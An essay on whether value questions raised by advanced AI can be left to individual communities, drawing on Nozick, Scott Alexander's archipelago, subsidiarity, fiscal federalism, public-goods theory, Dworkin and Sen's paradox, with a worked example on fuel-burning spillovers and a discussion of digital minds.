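# Value questions raised by advanced AI that cannot be settled locally

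## Localism and the exceptions it already admits

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems act as people want. One version of this goal is intent alignment. In a recorded conversation (Filan and Christiano, 2021), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano described an intent-aligned system as one that is "trying to do what we want it to do". Such a system leaves its users or operators to decide what is worth wanting.

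That division of labour leaves much undone. Suppose two neighbouring towns each have such an AI. One town wants to bring up its children without screens, and the other makes its living by selling games to children. Each AI works hard and honestly for its own town, but that does not settle which town should get its way. Making the AIs cleverer does not help, because both towns would have a cleverer one.

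LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, points out that people who call part of the alignment problem "normative" acknowledge that values are central but still have no framework for deciding which values should guide AI systems. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, finds no single fixed answer to the question "aligned to what?" Values differ between people and between groups, conflict with one another, and change over time, perhaps partly because of the AI systems themselves. One reply is to align AI with principles that come out of a fair process. Großmann finds this more plausible than choosing one value system as correct, but the difficulty then becomes saying what makes a process fair.

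Localism is the view that each community should settle contested questions of value for itself, rather than having one answer for everyone. Its appeal is that people don't have to settle arguments they have never managed to finish. The blogger Scott Alexander (2014), in *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism*, compares it to religious freedom, which lets Catholics and Protestants live side by side without first agreeing which of them is right. Intent-aligned AI looks like a good tool for this, because each community could have a capable assistant that takes its values as given, and no world committee would have to choose values for the machines. Roko (2024), in *The ELYSIUM Proposal*, extends the idea to individuals, with "separate individualized utopias" built from each person's extrapolated volition (roughly, what the person would want after learning more and thinking longer).

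Großmann's paper contains two warnings for localists. The first is a doubt that anyone can guarantee that a complex AI will stay aligned in open-ended use. Localists have to assume this doubt away, because their plan starts only once the technical work has succeeded. The second warning applies even if that work succeeds. AI systems that each serve their own principal well can still form a harmful collective, through competition and feedback between them. The same may be true of the communities that use them, in which case every community could get what it asked for and still end up in a world that none of them wanted. The main defenders of localism saw a version of this problem long before such AI existed, and they answered it by making exceptions.

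### Nozick's framework

The blog Survey & Range lists several inventors of the idea, including the philosophers Robert Nozick and Chandran Kukathas, the writers Nick Land and Curtis Yarvin, and Alexander. Nozick states it most carefully. Nozick (1974) begins *A Framework for Utopia*, the closing chapter of his libertarian book *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, with a thought experiment in which you can create any world, with any inhabitants, simply by imagining it. The inhabitants have the same power, so anyone who can think of a better world will go there. According to the reconstruction in Bader's *The framework for utopia*, a world lasts, or is stable, when none of its members can imagine another world that they believe to be stable and would rather live in. The people in a stable world therefore consider it the best possible one. But people differ in what they prefer, so there will be many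 stable worlds and no single one for everybody.

The real-world counterpart is a wide range of communities that people may enter if the members admit them, leave if they wish, and shape as they like. Nozick calls this arrangement the framework and gives several arguments for it. One is that people differ, and he lists Wittgenstein, Elizabeth Taylor, Picasso, Moses, Frank Sinatra and some three dozen others and asks whether one kind of life could be best for them all. Another is that goods conflict, and we shouldn't expect everyone to accept the same trade-offs. And even if one society were best for everyone, it is very unlikely that anyone could find it by designing it. Nozick prefers what he calls a filter device, a process that tries many candidates and drops the failures. In the framework, people do the filtering by deciding to stay or leave.

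Communities inside the framework need not be liberal. One may restrict which books circulate or limit sexual behaviour. A small communist community may refuse to let a member opt out of equal sharing while staying, even if arranging it would be easy. Members do have a right of exit, the enforceable freedom to leave. Nozick acknowledges that this right is worth less to established members, remarking that "If you don't like it here, don't join" has more force than telling a person to leave after half a lifetime of friendships. As a remedy, he proposes that new members can insist on a contract clause that compensates them if the community later changes its character, and can use the money to move out.

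In Nozick's thought experiment, one world can affect another only by drawing away its members. In the actual world, he concedes, communities "impinge upon one another", moving costs money, and some communities will try to keep their members ignorant of the alternatives. He therefore makes an exception for a central authority. From here on, "common authority" means whatever institution makes and enforces rules that bind all communities. Nozick's would stop communities from seizing each other's people and assets, adjudicate disputes that they cannot settle peacefully, and enforce the right to leave.

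Each job raises harder questions. What does a man owe if his neighbours paid for his education on the agreement that he would use it at home? Can someone leave to escape a punishment? Children must learn what else the world contains, but their parents may think it important that they never hear of the sexually free community a hundred miles away. Nozick resolves none of these problems. He says that the principles will be complicated and that he does not think anyone can now settle the framework's nature for good.

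Bader, who finds all of Nozick's main arguments for the framework inadequate, also objects that Nozick treats people's staying in a community as a sign that it suits them. When moving is expensive or a community coerces its members, people may stay even though they want to leave. A common authority that only protects the right to leave therefore cannot tell whether people stay because they are content or because they are stuck.

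### The tasks of UniGov

One of the two versions of Alexander's essay opens by crediting Nozick and "Mencius Moldbug", Yarvin's pen name, with the same utopia, which Nozick saw as the culmination of libertarian principles and Yarvin as the culmination of conservative ones. Alexander had come to it independently as a liberal, through a role-playing game. Some players wanted knights and others wanted starships, and nobody could explain why the players with starships had not conquered those with knights. Alexander's fix was a world government with superhuman powers, which held every homeland to the level of technology it had chosen and protected it from its neighbours. From the start, then, preserving diversity among very unequal powers required a strong central authority.

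Alexander's argument for the archipelago, a world of self-governing communities with different values where people may move from one to another, starts with the liberal principle that people may do as they like unless they harm others. He thinks the principle fails whether harm is defined narrowly or broadly. If harm means only violence and theft, the principle ignores real influences, such as a tobacco billboard that leads more people to smoke. If it includes anything that weakens the moral fabric of society, every faction can present its dislikes as harms, and the old wars over how others should live begin again. He proposes letting the factions separate. In his thought experiment, a wizard reveals an uncharted archipelago and gives a free ship to any group large enough to start a colony. Each colony writes a charter and admits people who agree with it.

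The wizard then adds a common authority, the United Government or UniGov. Slate Star Codex Abridged's *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014) reprints the fuller text, in which UniGov gains its powers one at a time. It first bans war, and every community contributes to a military whose only job is to crush invasions.

UniGov also polices harms that cross borders. If some communities emit so much carbon that the warming threatens others, UniGov makes them stop, by force if necessary. Carbon is an easy case because the damage is physical and nearly everyone would agree that it is damage. But someone in UniGov has to decide which effects count and how large they must be, so the dispute over whether to read harm strictly or loosely arises again, this time between communities rather than citizens.

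UniGov also keeps unwanted media, which Alexander calls "memetic contamination", out of communities. Nobody may broadcast media that objectify women to a community that doesn't want them, or import televisions into one that wants to live without technology. Each community decides how much contact it has with the others.

Alexander calls the next task the most important, and it partly undoes the one before. UniGov guarantees that anyone can leave their community. An atheist and lesbian daughter of a conservative Christian community can walk into a UniGov embassy and get a free flight to somewhere that suits her, and if the community coerces her in the slightest, UniGov destroys its city. Because children may be too young or too frightened to know that they can leave, UniGov also enforces strict laws on child-rearing and sends every child a teacher, who describes the other communities, gives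 "a basic non-brainwashed view of the world" and explains how to reach the nearest UniGov office. Parents who came to the islands to keep the outside world out must therefore let that much of it in. Whoever writes the syllabus has to decide what an unbrainwashed view is, and the communities are unlikely to agree on that.

The last task is dealing with people who use one community's services and then leave. Parents might move somewhere with high taxes and excellent schools, then go home once their children have grown. Communities can turn away obvious opportunists, and UniGov charges higher taxes to those who get through. Alexander recognises that giving this money to the communities they left could be wrong, since a lesbian who had fled the Christian community would then be subsidising it. He suggests that UniGov might keep the money and use the tax only as a deterrent.

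Alexander says that UniGov "does very very little", but by this point it has an army, a climate regulator, controls on broadcasting, a compulsory class and a tax on emigrants. In a later passage on racial separatists, he also has richer communities paying redistributive taxes to poorer ones. Most of these additions address a real way that one community, or its elders, could spoil the arrangement for others. But each one requires a value judgment that binds people who reject it, which localism was meant to avoid.

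The story also assumes free land, so dissenters who like none of the existing communities can always found another without displacing anyone. Alexander admits that the real world lacks this advantage. He also doubts that many people would use the freedom to leave that they already have. Americans can move to Canada or between fifty states with different taxes, schools and gun laws, but few do so for political reasons, because property, jobs, friends and family keep them where they are. He relies on impressions rather than migration statistics, but his point agrees with Bader's about the burden of moving. He concludes that the archipelago is a pure case to compare the world with, and that the world should move some way towards it, chiefly through subcultures and online communities that need no territory.

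### Subsidiarity

Localists need some principle for deciding which exceptions to allow, and the usual candidate is subsidiarity. Da Silva and Weinstock's *Subsidiarity as a Normative Political Concept* defines it as the presumption that final authority over a decision should belong to the claimant closest to the decision or to the people it affects; most versions add that this unit must be able to deal with the issue. The principle took shape in Catholic social thought and has a prominent place in the European Union. In practice, it puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to centralise a decision. A chapter of *Varieties of European Subsidiarity* (E-International Relations) distinguishes a negative side, which forbids unnecessary action from above, from a positive side, which requires action from above when smaller units cannot reach their ends alone.

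Two kinds of reason support the presumption. First, smaller units may produce the goods their members want more efficiently than a distant centre. Second, self-government is valuable, and people in small bodies take part in decisions. The chapter adds that dispersing power guards against tyranny and helps distinct cultures to last.

When the centre would plainly decide better, the argument from competence favours centralisation. The value of self-government still favours leaving the decision to the community, and the case for centralising has to outweigh it. Advanced AI may make it common for only the second rationale to support localism. If every council and every ministry can consult the same excellent adviser, neither will be much more competent than the other, and localism will have to rest mostly on the value of people running their own lives.

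UniGov's tasks meet the burden of proof in different ways. The carbon rule follows from the condition that the smaller unit must be able to do the job, since no island can protect its own coast from the rest of the world's emissions. A community is able to decide whether its members may leave, but UniGov takes that decision away because it does not trust the community to decide fairly. That is a moral reason, and some communities would reject it. The exit rule illustrates the chapter's main complaint about subsidiarity, which is that the principle requires good reasons for centralising without specifying which reasons are good, so advocates of a world state and radical anarchists could both appeal to it. The next section therefore gives a sharper test of whether a question is local.

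Localists writing about AI have begun to add to the list of exceptions. Unifixion's *Urgent Coordination Problems Require Narrow Mandates*, a 2026 defence of localism, accepts that nuclear proliferation, carbon emissions and limits on AI research may each require a global agency, and argues that the urgency of these problems is a reason to keep each agency's mandate as narrow as possible. Its example is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which it says would lose its influence over Iran's nuclear programme if activists used it to promote gay rights there. The advice is sensible, but the example is conjecture, and Unifixion concedes that powerful countries can ignore the agency anyway. The essay also describes UniGov as guarding only the right of exit, which leaves out most of what Alexander gave it to do. Narrow mandates limit a common authority's power over each question, but the number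 of questions given to such authorities can still grow.

The questions that communities cannot settle separately can be called the global agenda. Nozick and Alexander listed such questions for human communities, which could cause one another trouble through armies, smoke, broadcasts and taxpayers who fled. Communities with advanced AI will be able to do much more to one another, and perhaps to new kinds of beings within their own borders. It is unclear how much longer this makes the list of exceptions to localism.

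## How to tell whether a question is local

Subsidiarity leaves open what counts as a good reason to centralise. Economists who study federal countries have worked on this question for more than half a century. Their examples are usually mundane, such as drinking water, but two of their results give a usable test.

### Oates's theorem and Olson's rule

The economist Wallace Oates stated his decentralisation theorem in 1972. Suppose each town's parks benefit only its own residents, and a park costs the same whether the town or the national government builds it. Then giving each town the amount of parkland its residents want is always at least as good as having the national government pick one amount for every town. Towns want different amounts, so any single amount will be wrong for some of them.

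*Revisiting the "Decentralization Theorem"* (Koethenbuerger, 2007) states the theorem's conditions. Centralising must save no money, one community's choice must have no spillovers (effects on outsiders who had no say in it), and the central government must be limited to a uniform policy.

The last condition seems hard to justify, because a central government that knew what every town wanted could build twelve parks in one and two in another, and do as well as the towns themselves. Oates's defence is that local governments know things about local tastes and costs that a distant agency probably doesn't. Koethenbuerger mentions another possible reason, that towns may lie. If a government promises to fit services and taxes to whatever each town reports, a town that cares little for parks may misreport its wishes to avoid paying for everyone else's, and the government may have to fall back on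 one policy for all. Excellent AI advisers could weaken Oates's defence by helping the central government learn what people want. They would help less with the lying, since each town would have its own adviser working loyally for it.

The other result, proposed by the economist Mancur Olson in *The Principle of "Fiscal Equivalence"* (1969), concerns where to draw the boundaries. As Feld summarises this line of thought in *Fiscal Federalism and Political Decision Structures*, the citizens who benefit from a public service, those who pay for it and those who decide on it should all be the same group. The people in charge have too little reason to provide a service if outsiders benefit without paying, and too little reason to limit it if outsiders bear the costs. More broadly, the people a decision affects should be the ones who make it, and a question is local when they all live in one community.

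Read literally, Olson's rule would leave almost nothing local, because nearly every decision affects some outsider a little. *A Reconsideration of Environmental Federalism* (Oates, 2001) makes the rule more practical by sorting pollution into three cases. In one, such as drinking water, a town's water quality depends more or less on its own waste alone, so the town should set the standard. In another, such as greenhouse gases, every place depends on the world's total emissions. A tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect wherever someone emits it, even though the resulting climate differs from place to place, so no town controls its own outcome and a higher level of government has to set the standard.

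Most pollution falls between these cases. Smoke and dirty rivers harm the place that produces them and also some of its neighbours, depending on who emits how much and where. Oates thinks some central intervention is the natural response, but that a uniform standard will generally not be the best outcome. Actual law does not follow this reasoning. In 1970 the US Congress had a federal agency set air quality standards for the whole country, but in 1972 it told the states to set their own standards for water, and Oates cannot see a reason for the difference.

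### A worked example

Suppose two communities burn fuel. Community 1 would ideally burn 2 units and Community 2 would burn 8. Each loses the square of the difference between the amount it burns and the amount it prefers, so small gaps matter much less than large ones. Each also loses s, the size of the spillover, for every unit the other burns. Total welfare is the negative of the sum of these losses.

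Let s be 4. If each community chooses alone, each burns its preferred amount. Community 1 then loses 4 × 8 = 32 because of its neighbour, and Community 2 loses 4 × 2 = 8, so the total is −40.

If a common authority imposes one level on both communities, the best level is 3, which is below the midpoint of 5 because the authority counts the harm as well as the preferences. Community 1 is 1 unit from its preferred level and loses 1. Community 2 is 5 units away and loses 25. Each loses another 12 from the other's smoke. The total is −50, so the authority has made things worse, even though it counted the harm and the communities had ignored it.

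Third, the authority could charge each community 4 for every unit it burns, which equals the harm that unit does, and then let it choose how much to burn. A community that cuts back by d units loses d² but saves 4d in charges, so its best choice is to cut back by 2. The levels become 0 and 6. Each community loses 4 by cutting back, and Community 1 still loses 24 from its neighbour's smoke, so the total is −32. The charges don't affect the total, because somebody receives whatever the communities pay.

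With s = 8, Community 2 cuts back by 4. Community 1 would do the same, but it cannot burn a negative amount, so it burns 0.

| Arrangement | Levels, s = 4 | Total, s = 4 | Levels, s = 8 | Total, s = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each chooses alone | 2 and 8 | −40 | 2 and 8 | −80 |
| Best uniform level | 3 and 3 | −50 | 1 and 1 | −66 |
| Each pays for its harm, then chooses | 0 and 6 | −32 | 0 and 4 | −52 |

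The uniform rule does better than separate choice once s is above 6. Koethenbuerger finds the same broad pattern in a model of two regions where the spillovers are benefits, with separate choice better when spillovers are low and a uniform central policy better when they are high. But in the fuel example, charging each community for the harm it causes does better than both alternatives in both columns. A spillover is a reason for a common rule, and it takes a further argument to show that the rule should be the same for everyone. There is such an argument when the harm is very large. Once s reaches 16, the charge leads Community 2 to cut back to nothing as well, which is the same result as a flat ban.

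The totals don't show how the gains and losses are divided. At s = 4, the uniform level reduces Community 1's loss from 32 to 13 and raises Community 2's from 8 to 37. The more efficient levels of 0 and 6 would leave Community 1 with a loss of 28 before any payments, so it has a selfish reason to campaign for uniformity. Community 2 would reject the charge if its neighbour kept the money, since its loss would rise from 8 to 28. An agreement that each will burn 2 units less, with no payments, would leave both better off. At s = 8 that kind of agreement fails, because moving to levels of 0 and 4 leaves Community 2's loss unchanged, and someone would have to pay it to take part.

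### Who sets s

The example works because s is a given number. In practice someone has to choose its value, and Community 1 has a strong incentive to say 8, while Community 2 says 0.

Rough estimates can be good enough. If the true value is 4 and the authority sets the charge at 2, the total is −34, which is better than the −40 that results from leaving the communities alone. A charge of 9 would still be a slight improvement, but a charge of 10 would make things worse, with a total of −41. If the true value is 0, however, every charge makes things worse. So whether something is a harm at all can matter more than how large the harm is.

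Whether something counts as a harm is often a less scientific question than how large its effects are. Measurement can narrow a dispute about how much a tonne of carbon dioxide warms the planet, but it can't settle whether a simulated person can be wronged, or whether a community's disgust at its neighbours' customs counts as a loss.

The value s is also hard to use in practice because it is rarely a single number. Smoke from an upwind town does more damage than smoke from a downwind one. Two hundred communities would need 39,800 separate values, one for each community's effect on each of the others. Partly for this sort of reason, Oates considers taxing harm, the economist's usual remedy, less practical between governments. The central government would need to set different taxes on polluters in different places or different subsidies for each local government. He allows that neighbours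 may sometimes reach an efficient bargain without any central authority.

Some people will want a very capable AI to decide which questions are local, and it would probably be good at the measuring this requires. But Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, warns that if such an authority is better than any human institution at every task, the pressure to widen its mandate will be "structural and unrelenting". The same argument for handing over one question would apply to each new one.

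### Four ways a choice crosses borders

The letter s lumps together several kinds of effect that call for different remedies.

The clearest sign that a question is not local is that one community's actions directly harm people elsewhere, as with smoke, a leaked virus or an invasion. In such cases it makes sense to ask how large the damage is and who caused it, and the answers can help set charges or limits.

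People can use a shared resource without attacking anyone and still leave less for others, as when a boat takes fish from the open sea. The economist Scott Barrett points out in a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006) that a government can control a fishery within its territory by issuing licences, but international law does not let anyone exclude others from a fishery on the high seas. A remedy has to divide up the resource, so people have to agree on shares as well as on damage.

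Competitive pressure arises when a community copies a rival's choice because it would lose out by refusing. Localists should be wary of this category, because it can let communities treat any rival's success as a grievance. If a town loses residents to a better-run neighbour, the system is working as Nozick hoped. Oates describes models in which competition between communities produces efficient results, including for pollution. The models assume that communities are small, don't try to outmanoeuvre one another and have a full range of taxes and regulations.

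Without these conditions the results can change. Suppose that a town can tax only businesses, and that businesses can move. If the town raises its tax or tightens its pollution standard, it loses the firms that leave, even though they have only moved to another town. Every town reasons this way, so taxes end up too low and pollution too high, which is called a race to the bottom. Pollution can also move with the firms. Barrett notes that when some countries cut their emissions, dirty industry tends to move to others, whose emissions then rise.

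Free movement of people has a similar effect. *Oates' Decentralization theorem with Imperfect Household Mobility*, from the Paris School of Economics, summarises a model in which competing jurisdictions all set the same tax rate, as low as the cost of moving, and public services suffer. If the model is right, a world where leaving is as easy as in Alexander's archipelago would need some other way to pay for schools. *Think Locally, Act Locally* (2007), however, presents models with mobile capital and global spillovers, such as carbon emissions, in which separate decisions are efficient in important cases without any higher authority. As a rough test, a community that would make the same choice if its rivals held back is doing what it wants rather than responding to harmful pressure.

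Irreversible changes to everyone's options pose a more basic problem for local settlement. Nozick's filter device works only if a community can fail without causing the others to fail, so that people can learn from the failure and leave. A change that nobody can undo removes that possibility. It also defeats Olson's rule, because many of the people affected haven't been born and cannot take part in the decision. Charging for the harm is of little use if nobody will be alive to collect the payment. Some irreversible changes are very good, though. Eradicating smallpox changed the options of every later community, and probably none of them would want the disease back.

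These categories overlap. A community that races to build a dangerous AI system may put pressure on its rivals, harm its neighbours and close off everyone's future through a single project.

### How many communities must take part

Even when a question is shared, it matters how many communities have to join in. Economists approach this through public goods. One person's use of a public good leaves no less for others, and nobody can keep others from using it. In Barrett's example, if someone reduces the glare of city lights during a meteor shower, everyone nearby sees it better, including those who did nothing. Each person is therefore tempted to free-ride by letting others do the work.

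The economist Jack Hirshleifer saw that this temptation depends on how individual efforts combine. His paper *From weakest-link to best-shot* (1983) compares three rules, which set the amount everyone enjoys equal to the sum of the individual efforts, the smallest effort, or the largest effort.

Climate protection follows the sum rule, so it doesn't matter who cuts a tonne of emissions, and the effort can succeed without every country taking part. In *Why Cooperate?*, a review of a book by Barrett, Anomaly (2009) observes that Monaco and Montenegro emit too little to make a real difference. The big emitters do have to join, but each would prefer the others to do the cutting.

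In a weakest-link problem, everyone's safety depends on the least careful participant. If each household on an island looks after one stretch of the sea wall, the sea comes in at the lowest stretch. Barrett's example is antibiotic resistance. If doctors in one country prescribe carelessly, resistant germs can develop there and spread everywhere, however careful other countries have been. He thinks defence against bioterrorism is also a weakest-link problem, and that this distorts how countries spend. A country that can't rely on others to stop an attack will spend less on prevention and more on vaccines for itself.

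Weakest-link problems need everyone to contribute, but Hirshleifer finds that free-riding is a milder problem in them than under the sum rule. A household that neglects its wall floods itself too, and a neighbour's extra effort cannot make up for it. Harrison and Hirshleifer tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods* and found that the theory held up well. The difficulty comes from communities that cannot do their part or don't care whether the sea comes in.

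Eradicating smallpox cost about $100 million beyond what countries would have spent on controlling the disease, and it has saved the world about $1.35 billion a year, according to figures that Barrett cites. Yet the programme's historians say that it nearly failed. The countries where the disease persisted paid for most of the work inside their borders. Some were too poor to finish the job alone, and failure in any one of them would have undone everybody's work, but foreign governments gave little beyond what the World Health Organization required of them.

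When the largest effort decides the result, a single community is enough. Research funded by one American charity produced two polio vaccines that are used worldwide. Barrett's rule of thumb is that the country with the most to gain will probably go ahead alone if its gain exceeds the whole cost. If no single country gains enough, several have to pool their money, as European governments did for the physics laboratory CERN. Hirshleifer expects free-riding to be worst for this kind of good, since any effort short of the best is wasted and everyone would like someone else to make the best one.

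It can also be a problem when something needs only one participant, because a single community can then supply it to the whole world over the objections of those who don't want it. *Meeting Global Challenges* (2006), by the same international task force, acknowledges that a public good that is highly desirable for one group may not be so for another.

### Coordination and agreement on values

People can disagree deeply about how to live and still drive on the same side of the road. Barrett observes that neighbouring countries rarely differ on this. Sweden switched sides in 1967 to reduce accidents, without being forced to. Air travel takes more organisation. International rules require air traffic controllers to speak English as well as the local language. But once these rules exist, nearly everyone wants to follow them, because a common language is useful when others use it. The main danger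 is getting stuck with a poor standard, as some economists think happened with the typewriter keyboard layout.

Other questions need enforcement even though everyone has the same goal. Most governments wanted to save the ozone layer, but each might have preferred to keep using a few of the chemicals that destroy it. The Montreal Protocol, the treaty that banned those chemicals, restricted trade with countries that stayed out and, after 1990, compensated poorer countries for the cost of joining. Its threats had to be both severe and believable. Barrett explains that severe threats tend to be less believable, because a punishment that hurts its target usually hurts the countries imposing it too, and they may not go through with it. In slides on climate agreements, he calls the international system "very bad at enforcement" and "very good at coordination". He recommends turning enforcement problems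 into coordination problems where possible, for example by agreeing on a technology that each country will want to adopt once enough others have.

No such trick is available when people disagree about the goal. Anomaly criticises Barrett for treating a worldwide ban on therapeutic cloning and genetic enhancement as a global public good. He argues that the idea of a public good is appealing because everybody can see that some outcomes are good, whatever their morals. But many people have no informed opinion about cloning, and others would welcome it. A ban might still be right, but its supporters would have to argue for it on moral grounds. I think Anomaly's warning applies well beyond cloning, because calling something a public good can be a way of setting s without admitting it.

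A single issue can contain all of these. Communities might easily agree on a label for AI-written messages, struggle to catch people who omit it, and never agree on when persuasion becomes manipulation. Separating the parts keeps the hardest one from delaying the rest. In the table below, "everyone" means everyone able to affect the outcome, and the entries give only the main features of each question.

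| Question | How it crosses borders | Who must take part | What they must agree on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creating and treating digital minds | Competitive pressure; irreversible change if such minds become very numerous | Everyone, if the aim is that nobody mistreats them (weakest link) | Values, above all whether these minds matter morally |
| Dangerous capabilities and weapons | Direct harm; irreversible change | Everyone (weakest link) | Little about values, much about enforcement |
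| Space and shared resources | Use of a shared resource; irreversible change | Those able to take large shares (sum of efforts) | Coordination to avoid collisions; values on fair shares |
| Persuasion across borders | Direct harm | The largest senders (sum of efforts) | Coordination on labels; values on what counts as manipulation |
| Rules of AI development | Competitive pressure; irreversible change | Every leading developer for limits (weakest link); one for a safety discovery (single best effort) | Coordination on tests; values on how much risk is acceptable |

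## Whether moral objection alone makes a question global

Suppose a community seals itself off from the world, makes its own power, trades with nobody and sends out no broadcasts. It creates digital minds, meaning minds that run on computers and whose experiences or interests may matter morally, and torments them for entertainment. People elsewhere are appalled, though none of the four ways a choice can cross a border applies. The community does no damage outside, takes nothing from a shared resource, puts no pressure on rivals, and could stop tomorrow without having changed anyone else's options.

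A moral externality is a spillover that consists only in outsiders objecting on moral grounds to what happens inside a community. If such objections were enough to make a question global, hardly anything would stay local, since almost every way of life offends someone. But if they never counted, even slavery would apparently be a local matter, as long as it had no other effects on outsiders.

### Reasons to ignore objections

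The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin distinguished personal preferences, which concern the goods and opportunities a person will enjoy, from external preferences, which concern what other people should get. A white applicant may like a segregated law school because it reduces competition for places, which is a personal preference, or because he despises black people, which is an external one. Dworkin thought that a government adding up its citizens' preferences should count only the personal ones. Counting external preferences undermines the apparent fairness of weighing everyone's wishes equally, because a person's chances then depend partly on what others think of them. It also means that enough disgusted people can outweigh any harm to a small minority.

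Dworkin's argument rests on what he called the right to treatment as an equal, which he set out in *The DeFunis Case*, a 1976 essay in The New York Review of Books about law school admissions. It is a right to the same concern as everyone else, though not always the same share. If one sick child is dying and the other is merely uncomfortable, a parent who tosses a coin for the last dose of medicine does not show them equal concern. The philosopher H. L. A. Hart objected that ignoring people's external preferences could itself deny them equal concern, because it treats something they care about as worthless.

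In a later exchange of letters in The New York Review of Books, a reader pointed out that support for welfare programmes also depends on external preferences. Dworkin replied that having them is not wrong, and that nobody could be a liberal without some. An official may argue that a caste system is unjust, and that argument succeeds or fails on its merits. But the official may not treat the number of people who dislike caste as a reason in itself. If the same rule holds between communities, outsiders' outrage at a practice has no weight of its own, though the practice may still be wrong.

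Langlois (2022), in *Modularity, Identity, and the Constitutional Diagonal*, reaches a similar conclusion from economics. He discusses "moralisms", the legal scholars Calabresi and Melamed's term for harms that reach people only as information, such as the distress of learning that a stranger has sold a kidney. He accepts that these are real externalities, and he follows the economist Ronald Coase in seeing harm as symmetrical. Allowing the sale hurts the objector and banning it hurts the seller, so the legal question is whose interest to protect.

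Langlois's answer depends on what a court can check. It is usually easy for a court to verify that smoke or noise has crossed a boundary, but it has no objective way to tell how much an objector suffers, or whether they suffer at all. If it paid compensation, more people would claim to be suffering. In the fuel example, this would be like letting Community 1 choose s by describing its feelings. Langlois doubts that AI could solve the problem, because these harms often involve fundamental values. He concludes that it may well be best to give the right to the person whose conduct others object to, though he expects aggrieved people to keep trying to change the rules.

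### Sen's paradox

Both arguments suggest that communities should run their own affairs and ignore each other's disapproval. In *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, the economist Amartya Sen (1970) showed that society cannot always let individuals decide seemingly private matters, such as the colour of their walls or whether they sleep on their backs, and still respect everyone's preferences.

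Suppose we want a rule that turns individuals' rankings of the options into a ranking for society. Sen's conditions are modest:

- The rule must work whatever rankings people have.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, society must prefer it too. This is the Pareto principle.
- At least two people must each have the final say over at least one pair of options.

Society's ranking must also never go round in a circle, because then no option would be best.

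In Sen's example, there is one copy of a racy novel, and either Prude reads it (a), Lewd reads it (b), or nobody does (c). Prude ranks the options c, a, b, since he would rather suffer through the book himself than let Lewd enjoy it. Lewd ranks them a, b, c, since he would most like to see Prude read it. The choice between a and c concerns only Prude's reading, so Prude decides it, and society must rank c above a. The choice between b and c is Lewd's, so society must rank b above c. Both men prefer a to b, so the Pareto principle ranks a above b. Society therefore ranks a above b, b above c, and c above a.

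Geist's lecture slides, also titled *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (2009), give the general proof that every such rule fails for some set of rankings. In the proof, Person 1 has the final say between x and y, and Person 2 between z and w. There are three cases.

1. The two pairs are the same. If the two people disagree, society must prefer x to y and also y to x.
2. The pairs share one option. If x and w are the same option, let Person 1 rank x, y, z and Person 2 rank y, z, x, as Prude and Lewd do. Person 1's say puts x above y, Person 2's puts z above x, and both prefer y to z, which completes a circle.
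3. All four options are different. Let Person 1 rank them w, x, y, z and Person 2 rank them y, z, w, x. Person 1's say puts x above y, and Person 2's puts z above w. Both prefer w to x and y to z. Society must therefore rank w above x, x above y, y above z, and z above w, which is another circle.

So no rule can meet all the conditions. The same reasoning applies if Prude and Lewd are communities and localism gives each the final say over its own practices. If both insist on their rights, Lewd reads the book, although both would prefer that Prude read it. Localism can therefore produce an arrangement that every community likes less than another available one.

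Geist considers several ways out. One is to disregard nosy preferences, as Dworkin would, but then someone would have to judge people's reasons for holding them. Prude may simply dislike Lewd's pleasures, or he may fear how Lewd will behave after reading the book. Another way out is for Prude to give up his right not to read the book, which leaves both men better off by their own standards.

Some of Sen's critics tried to avoid the result by defining liberalism to protect only choices that do not affect others' welfare, with offence counting as an effect. In a reply also titled *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, Sen (1971) called this an "empty box" because it would protect a person's freedom only while nobody objected. Localists should reject the equivalent rule for communities, because unpopular practices need protection most.

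### Objections on behalf of a victim

These arguments treat a moral objection as a fact about the objector, who is upset to some degree and may be exaggerating. But people who object to slavery are mainly saying that slaveholders are harming someone, not reporting their own discomfort. If outsiders' distress were the problem, the sealed community could solve it by hiding the torment better, without stopping it.

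On this view, none of the arguments above protects slavery. An enslaved person's wish to be free is a personal preference, so Dworkin's sum includes it. Langlois's measurement problem is less serious, because an inspector can look for chains and bills of sale without asking outsiders how they feel. Choosing to own someone also differs from choosing how to sleep, because it governs another person's life as well as the owner's. Slavery within a single community breaks Olson's rule that the people a decision affects should make it, because the enslaved people have no say.

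Localists can reject slavery without appealing to anyone's disgust. Nozick and Alexander tolerate harsh communities because members can leave, but slaves by definition cannot. Outsiders who enforce the right to leave are protecting the condition that made the community's independence acceptable.

Animals are a harder case, because a hen cannot go to one of UniGov's embassies and communities disagree about whether hurting a hen wrongs anyone. A vegetarian community may see millions of victims in its neighbour's farms, while the neighbour sees none and regards the vegetarians as Prudes. The principle that victims count doesn't settle which of them is right, but it lets them argue about what hens can feel instead of who is more offended. Evidence bears on what hens can feel, though it may not settle how much the feeling matters.

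Even if everyone agreed that animals matter, they would not all support the same policy. Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, contrasts deep ecologists, who want to preserve wild ecosystems along with the suffering in them, with animal welfarists, who would reduce that suffering even if it meant removing most habitats. A common authority that counted animals as victims would still have to choose between protecting wild animals from people and protecting them from one another.

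Digital minds make exit even less useful as a safeguard. A community could design them never to ask to leave, or even to ask to stay, and their apparent consent would then show little except what their makers wanted. If the digital minds in a sealed community can suffer, its isolation is a reason for more concern, because nobody outside can see what is happening or help. If they cannot suffer, a ban would take away a pastime without protecting anyone. The next section discusses which digital beings could be victims.

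Appeals to victims are easy to abuse. Prude can call Lewd a victim of his own reading, and others can speak for ancestors, the nation or a child's soul. Alexander's worry about broad definitions of harm applies here too, because every faction could claim to be protecting someone from whatever it dislikes. It would help to count a being as a victim only if its own life goes worse and it did not accept the treatment while free to refuse. Lewd can speak for himself, so Prude's claim fails. But people will still disagree about whether animals, fetuses and digital minds have lives that can go worse.

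If each community decided who counts as a victim, a community accused of abuse would judge its own case. A minimum rule that binds every community could remedy this without imposing a uniform way of life, because each community could still adopt stricter rules. For example, a ban on tormenting digital minds would stop the sealed community from doing so, while its neighbours could refuse to create such minds at all.

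### Moral public goods

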